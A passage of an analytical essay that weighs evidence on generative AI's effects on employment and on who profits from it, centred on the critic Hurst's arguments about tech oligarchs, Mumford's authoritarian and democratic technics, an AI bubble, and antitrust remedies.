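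Ng predicts that AI will create far more jobs than it destroys, and he cites strong hiring of software engineers and a US unemployment rate of 4.3 percent. His company, DeepLearning.AI, sells AI courses, so he has an incentive to be optimistic about careers in the field. The national unemployment rate could also stay low while one trade or age group did badly. But it is evidence against the claim that mass unemployment has already arrived.

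The layoffs had other causes too. The United States added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, down from 1.46 million in 2024. McNerney (2026), in *AI could cause a Jobs Armageddon. We can't let it happen*, wants action on AI but concedes that many economists partly blame tariffs, immigration policy and high interest rates for the slowdown. Many employers would have cut jobs in this economy without AI, and some had an obvious motive to cite AI as a more flattering reason.

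### Young employees and freelancers

Payroll records can show changes in employment without relying on employers' explanations for layoffs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used monthly data on millions of US workers from the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compared employment by age from late 2022 to July 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell 13 percent relative to the least exposed. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

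The economists compared workers within the same company at the same time, so a general fall in a company's sales cannot explain the result, but something that particularly affects junior programmers still could. For example, a company that overhired in 2021 might stop recruiting graduates long before it dismissed anyone experienced.

Two Harvard researchers, Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, found a similar pattern in records of 62 million workers at 285,000 US companies. Junior employment fell at companies that adopted generative AI, compared with companies that did not, mostly because they hired fewer people. Goldman Sachs also thinks that AI has held back hiring more than it has destroyed existing jobs, according to O'Reilly's *Scenario Planning for AI and the Jobless Future*. Employers don't have to announce or justify leaving a vacancy unfilled, so a count of layoffs blamed on AI can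 miss its effect on people who were never hired. The count can also exaggerate AI's effect on people who had jobs, because employers may use AI as a pretext for layoffs.

Broader studies have found much smaller effects. The Yale Budget Lab, also cited by O'Reilly, found no massive shift of US workers between occupations from 2022 to 2025. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours. These results can be consistent with Stanford's. If young people in the most exposed jobs were 2 percent of all workers, a 13 percent fall in their number would affect only about a quarter of one percent of the workforce. In *The work AI can't do (but I can)*, Alice Ramoff (2026), an intern at Oxford Economics, reported that the firm still saw no meaningful job losses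 from AI in April 2026, though she was worried about finding work anyway.

The evidence of displacement is stronger for freelancers, whose clients can replace them without a layoff. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared freelancers on Upwork before and after ChatGPT's release, using those in less affected occupations as a control group. Writers and others in exposed fields got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less. Earnings fell further than jobs, so the remaining work apparently paid less too. Slashdot's *Generative AI Already Taking White Collar Jobs and Wages*, which excerpts a Financial Times report, adds that the freelancers with the highest earnings and most completed jobs were no better protected.

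Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu studied about 1.4 million job advertisements on a freelance platform between July 2021 and July 2023. After ChatGPT appeared, advertisements for work that AI could easily automate, such as writing and coding, fell 21 percent relative to work that depended more on manual skills. Advertisements for image creation fell 17 percent after the image generators arrived. Britain's Society of Authors surveyed about 800 of its members in January 2024, and 26 percent of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI, although people who had lost work were probably keener to reply.

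These figures are from the early months of generative AI, and the models are now far better. Later evidence about copywriters comes largely from their own accounts. Willison (2025), in *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry*, discusses 12 accounts that Merchant collected. One is from a person who used to be able to offer other people jobs and now edited AI text. Annabel Beales, who wrote about gardening, overheard her boss tell a colleague to "just put it in ChatGPT." In her account, excerpted in Slashdot's *The Workers Who Lost Their Jobs To AI*, her manager assured her that her job was safe, but the company dismissed her six weeks later. Merchant asked for stories of harm, so we can't tell from his collection how common it is, but in Beales's account, AI is hard to explain as a pretext for the dismissal.

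### How AI can take work it does badly

Critics of AI often say that it cannot do people's jobs and that it is taking them. Both can be true if buyers accept worse work. Willison (2023) reproduced a post by a copywriter whose biggest client had switched to ChatGPT. The client admitted that ChatGPT's work wasn't nearly as good but said he could not ignore the profit margin. The Nottinghamshire knitters had earlier lost business to worse stockings in the same way.

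Software can also eliminate jobs without being able to do any whole job itself. On Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, the journalist Casey Newton recalls an earlier guest, James Manyika of Google, explaining that a task is much easier to automate than a job. But if a publisher's ten writers spend 40 percent of their time on first drafts, and software takes over all the drafting, six writers can do the remaining work and the other four could lose their jobs. The publisher may keep all ten if lower costs lead it to commission more articles, as optimists such as Ng expect.

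A boss can also overestimate the software. Doctorow has long argued that AI can't do your job but that an AI salesman can convince your boss to fire you anyway. In a talk that Willison (2025) quoted, he said investors are promised that the boss will keep half of a dismissed worker's salary and give the AI company the other half. Miessler, in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, objects that Doctorow underestimates what AI can already do and where it is heading. This objection has become stronger as the models have improved. A boss who dismissed programmers because of AI in 2023 was probably overestimating it, but one who does so in late 2026 might not be, since AI agents now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

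Current models still fall short on much professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings.

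Two Claude models performed at a contractor's level on one task, analyzing a data center. Epoch's staff could reasonably conclude from these results that AI cannot yet do their jobs, but a contractor who analyzes data centers for a living would have good reason to worry.

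## Who profits from generative AI

Critics who say that generative AI enriches only a few people usually argue that a few companies control the computing power and the best models. They add that these companies obtain human work cheaply while workers and creators bear the losses, and conclude that the gains go to the owners. That conclusion needs more support, because competition can force companies to pass savings on to customers, and a company can lose money on a technology it controls.

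### Hurst's version of the argument

Hurst came closest to making the whole argument in the Creative Good column *How the powerful want us to see AI* (2026). It begins with a story about Isaac Newton that Hurst took from the historian Peter Dear, his radio guest that week. English authorities in the early 1700s presented gravity as a law that God imposed on passive matter, which made it seem natural for rulers to impose laws on passive subjects. Hurst thinks technology executives are equally self-serving when they call AI godlike or inevitable.

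Hurst argues that the "oligarchs," his word for technology billionaires with political power, have bet the American economy on a kind of AI "dominated by a few companies." He says the public helps fund it through pension fund investments and higher electricity prices, and also suffers drained aquifers and polluted air. He expects the bet to fail, but only after the oligarchs have collected their money and left everyone else "holding the bag."

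Hurst listed the five most valuable companies to show where power lies. Nvidia, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon were then worth more than $17 trillion together. That total exaggerates their stake in AI, since Apple makes about half its revenue from iPhones. Hurst also counted pension savers only among the people who pay, although their funds own shares in these companies and gain when the shares rise. But the richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of household-owned stock, so a boom in technology shares still mostly benefits people who were already rich.

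Hurst says less about creators and workers. The Open Markets Institute, an antitrust group, makes the claim about cheap creative work more clearly. Its November 2023 report warned that Big Tech's control of AI would worsen "the undermining of compensation for creative work," according to a summary on beSpacific. On workers, Hurst (2026) points to the Washington Post in *Where AI doesn't belong*. The paper had just laid off hundreds of journalists. Its owner is Jeff Bezos, whose company Amazon had spent $75 million on a film about Melania Trump and was discussing an investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI. These figures show what Bezos and Amazon could afford, but not that AI caused the layoffs.

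The best-supported part of the argument concerns who controls computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google received more than 60 percent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group, and Nvidia designs most of the chips. The Nation's *Silicon Landlords* blames the large cloud companies for crowding out earlier AI research with methods that need huge amounts of data and computing power.

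Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, dispute that so few people are in charge. They object to the idea that AI is something Silicon Valley does to everyone else. They were responding to a viral essay by Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company. Hurst attacked the same essay as hype, but he agrees with Shumer on this point.

On December 29, 2025, Hurst interviewed Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who worked in the Biden White House. Wu argues that large platforms make money by extraction, which means using their position as intermediaries to take money from the people they connect while providing little in return. ECGI's *Are Big Tech's Regulators Cowards?* gives the example of Amazon's sponsored search results, which earn it $37 billion a year. In Creative Good's *Life in an age of extraction* (2026), Hurst endorsed Wu's book and hoped for anything that would break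 Big Tech's "chokehold" on the economy.

Chatbots don't yet fit Wu's description well, because many people use them for free and can easily switch to another. This could change once people depend on one that stores their history. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026.

The other guest was Chris Gilliard, a scholar of surveillance. The first links in Hurst's (2024) notes for *Chris Gilliard on what AI is really for* are about Sam Altman's wish for an AI that knows everything about a user's life, and his remark that it might one day have to testify against that user. A listener wrote in the chat that if AI could testify, it would. Hurst replied, "They're trying to break it to us gently." If the companies want people's information as well as their money, a chatbot may be worth running even at a loss.

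### The Plutopia interview and local AI

On November 16, 2026, Hurst was a guest on the Plutopia podcast with Jon Lebkowsky, Scoop Sweeney and Wendy Grossman. He argued that Big Tech's pursuit of growth harms people through surveillance, addictive platforms and increasingly close ties to government. They also discussed smart glasses, alternatives to Google, and the value of independent media and meeting face to face.

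Hurst said he uses AI in a limited way, for searches that he checks against the original sources. He worried about people's dependence on chatbots, AI's harm to the environment and an investment bubble. Lebkowsky suggested that useful AI might outlast a crash even if the inflated expectations collapsed.

Hurst similarly predicted that AI would run on people's own computers and become "a normal technology like anything else." But he said the names of Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg would "live in infamy" once people understood what the oligarchs had done to everyone else "in order to buy one more mansion." He hoped people would have the technology under a different system, with "a different kind of leadership structure."

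The line about mansions doesn't explain motive well. Altman received no stake in OpenAI when it restructured in October 2025, though he is rich from other investments. Hurst gave a more convincing explanation in his January column, where he wrote that billionaires already have all the money they could spend and want "full control of the future."

His forecast about local AI is already partly true because of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and that the best American open-weight model was about six months behind.

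Few people could run the largest of these at home. An earlier Kimi model had a trillion parameters, which take up about 500 gigabytes even at four bits each, while an ordinary laptop has perhaps 16 gigabytes of memory. Smaller models do fit, and once someone has downloaded one, its developer cannot read the user's questions, raise the price or withdraw the copy.

Open weights therefore spread control over using AI much more widely than control over making it. Training a leading model still requires spending a fortune on chips, and the developer alone decides what goes into it and whether to release the next one. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, comes from Amazon. Open weights also don't help a freelance illustrator whose former client now generates pictures on a laptop instead of in a data center.

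Hurst's habits show how hard it is to avoid the large companies. Duck.ai hides the user's identity, but it sends many questions to models from companies such as OpenAI, which charge for access. Proton's Lumo, his other example in *When is it OK to use AI?*, comes closer to keeping money from the oligarchs because Proton runs open-weight models on its own servers.

### Mumford's two kinds of technology

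Hurst's hope for a different system draws heavily on Lewis Mumford, who gave a speech in 1963 and published it the next year as *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*. Mumford thought two kinds of technology had existed side by side since the late Stone Age. He described authoritarian technology as system-centered and immensely powerful but unstable, and democratic technology as people-centered and relatively weak, but "resourceful and durable." By democratic technology he meant small-scale methods that a craftsman or farmer directs himself.

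Hurst was using this distinction before ChatGPT came out. In *Moralists, unite* (2022), he applied it to surveillance cameras in New York's subway and to Boeing, whose leaders he accused of putting growth ahead of passengers' lives before two 737 MAX crashes. He quoted the same passage in Creative Good's *My view of the future vs. Peter Thiel's* (2025) to warn about technology companies allying with an authoritarian government.

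A chatbot running in a company's data center is clearly an authoritarian technology in Mumford's sense. A model running on a laptop is harder to classify, because its user directs it but could never have built it.

In his notes on AI music, Hurst quoted Mumford's phrase "a magnificent bribe." Mumford granted that the modern system offers ordinary people food, transport, medicine and entertainment on a scale few had ever enjoyed, provided that they take what it offers and ask for nothing else. On this view, people can benefit from a technology and still lose control over it, so the concentration argument can hold even if millions of people find AI useful.

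### The bubble that was ready to pop

In his September 2024 program *What if no one wants AI?*, Hurst doubted that people wanted AI at all. He argued that the AI bubble was ready to pop, that companies were jamming AI into everything, and that its spread would "ruin your day" if nothing changed. These claims fit together if companies add AI to impress investors rather than to please customers.

Hurst cited other people's evidence that generative AI was a bubble. One study found that shoppers were less willing to buy a vacuum cleaner or television when the description mentioned AI. Goldman Sachs doubted in a report that the spending would pay off, and the writer Ed Zitron predicted that the generative AI boom "will ultimately collapse." Hurst's examples of unwanted AI included a $10,000 "smart" basketball hoop in a Manhattan park. It had lost its internet connection, and two friends were playing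 at an ordinary hoop nearby. To illustrate AI's dangers, he quoted Larry Ellison of Oracle, who looked forward to AI surveillance that would keep citizens "on their best behavior."

By December 2026 the bubble had not popped. OpenAI reported 200 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2024 and 800 million in October 2025, and more than a billion people now use AI. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from about $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). That is roughly three times what they spent in 2024.

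Anyone who sold technology shares because of the program would have missed a large rise. Hurst had given no date, though, and wrote only that the bubble "will pop eventually" in a newsletter at about the same time. That forecast is nearly useless to an investor because it can never be proved wrong.

Hurst was closer to the truth about public opinion. In Pew polling that Salon (2026) reported in June, only 16 percent of Americans expected AI to be positive for society, while 40 percent expected it to be negative. Many people evidently use AI even though they would not have chosen it for the country.

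A crash could still come. In *The AI Bubble is Bursting*, Howey treats the collapse of the investment bubble and the end of the hype as separate events, and he does not expect AI itself to disappear. The usual precedent is the dot-com crash, which hit Hurst's firm. Telecom companies went bankrupt, but later owners used their fiber-optic cables cheaply. Less might survive an AI crash, because chips go out of date much faster than cables, although people would keep the models they had downloaded.

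### Whether the owners are really gaining

The AI boom has been expensive for the companies expected to profit from it. By June 2025, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle were spending a record 60 percent of their operating cash flow on capital projects such as data centers, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025). In *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026), The Next Web reported that Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more cash than their businesses brought in.

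OpenAI's position looked worse. An estimate in IEEE ComSoc's *AI is more than a bubble; it's a data center debt bomb* (2025) put its bill for running models on Microsoft's Azure cloud at more than $12.4 billion over seven quarters, against implied revenue of at least $6.8 billion. OpenAI's suppliers can still profit while it loses money for years, because its Azure payments are revenue for Microsoft, and a good part of what Microsoft spends on data centers goes to Nvidia.

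Shareholders can also gain before anyone makes a profit. Google and Amazon, for example, own parts of Anthropic. When new investors buy Anthropic shares at a higher price, accounting rules require existing owners to revalue their stakes and report the increase as income, although they have sold nothing. An analysis quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026) found that Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia reported $69.2 billion of non-operating gains in the first quarter of 2026, and attributed much of that quarter's earnings growth to illiquid paper gains. Paper gains can vanish, but OpenAI's current and former employees have already turned gains into cash, selling $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025.

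Heavy spending and losses undermine the simpler claim that AI companies are getting rich by selling AI for more than it costs them, but they don't refute Hurst. Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) predicted that companies' use of AI would hurt workers and consumers and also disappoint most investors. That outcome would concentrate power without producing much profit.

Whether the public would bear the losses depends on who financed the data centers. If Meta pays from its own cash, the losses fall on its shareholders, Zuckerberg most of all. But Meta financed Hyperion, a huge data center in Louisiana, through a joint venture that sold about $27 billion of debt. Pension funds and insurers are large buyers of corporate bonds, so Hurst's worry about pensions becomes more reasonable as borrowing grows.

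The Bulletin cites the labor economist Ron Hetrick, who suggests that technology companies are cutting staff to help pay for AI. If so, people are losing their jobs because of spending on AI, even though it does none of their work.

### Workers' share and users' benefits

Labor's share of US national income has fallen, as we would expect if the gains from AI were going to owners instead of workers. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. According to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026), 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which that share is below half.

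AI is only one possible cause. The share was about 58 percent in 1970 and had been falling for decades before ChatGPT, as unions weakened, production moved abroad and sales shifted to very profitable companies with relatively few employees. Simon Johnson, in Project Syndicate's *The World According to the Oligarchs*, attributes large gains for the wealthy to 40 years of reorganizing work with technology.

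Gross domestic income includes tariff revenue, so higher tariffs can reduce labor's share of it even if nobody takes a pay cut. It also includes depreciation, and data centers add a lot of that because their chips are short-lived. The AI boom could therefore lower labor's share without replacing any workers. Labor's share can also fall while pay rises. If national income grows from $100 to $110 and pay from $51 to $54.50, labor's share drops from 51% to about 49.5%.

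These figures leave out the benefit to users. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, which comes to $97 billion a year for about 82 million users. The companies' US revenue from these products in 2024 was about $7 billion, so by this measure most of the benefit went to users.

The estimate leaves out losses to people whose work AI replaced, and the amount people would want for giving something up is not always a good measure of its value. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that students wanted about $59 to leave TikTok for a month while their friends stayed, but would pay $28 to have everyone leave. Some people may likewise use AI mainly because their classmates or competitors do. Still, the estimate makes it hard to argue that only the owners benefit.

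### What Hurst would do about it

Hurst is milder about AI itself than about the people who sell it. He wrote in February 2026 that AI "can actually be a helpful tool" and that the obstacle was "a handful of unethical companies." In 2023, he had already proposed in *AI plus whatever* taking Big Tech's concentration of power and throwing it in the river.

In the column about Thiel, Hurst gives his most specific list of reforms: antitrust, privacy regulation, data portability and more ethical leadership. He thinks any reform worth fighting for is likely to take a generation or more. He had earlier praised Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, for taking on monopolies.

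Antitrust has gone badly for that camp since then. Lina Khan left the Federal Trade Commission in January 2025, and that November a judge rejected the agency's attempt to break up Meta. Another judge had ruled that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, but in September 2025 he refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser, partly because generative AI had brought new competition.

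Even a successful breakup would leave much of Hurst's complaint unaddressed. Ten AI companies could copy an author's books as easily as two, and competition between them would make it cheaper to replace a copywriter. Privacy law protects personal data more than published novels, and data portability helps customers switch chatbots but doesn't help musicians get paid. The list omits taxing AI profits, compensating creators and strengthening unions, which would more directly affect who gets the money.

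Hurst also wants people to act without waiting for the government. He urges readers to refuse AI slop, cancel Amazon Prime and get rid of their Ring cameras. But more than half of Amazon's operating profit comes from its cloud business, so someone who quits Prime still adds to Amazon's income by using other companies' websites that run on its servers.

Building alternatives, like the repair café and the seed company at Hurst's Gel conference, takes longer but fits Mumford's ideas better. In *Maybe we should all go offline*, Hurst decided to stay on the internet and the radio to warn people, and to keep writing letters by hand. He was more hopeful after the midterm elections, and in a Creative Good column on November 6, 2026, he took the results as proof that voters could defeat "growth at any cost."
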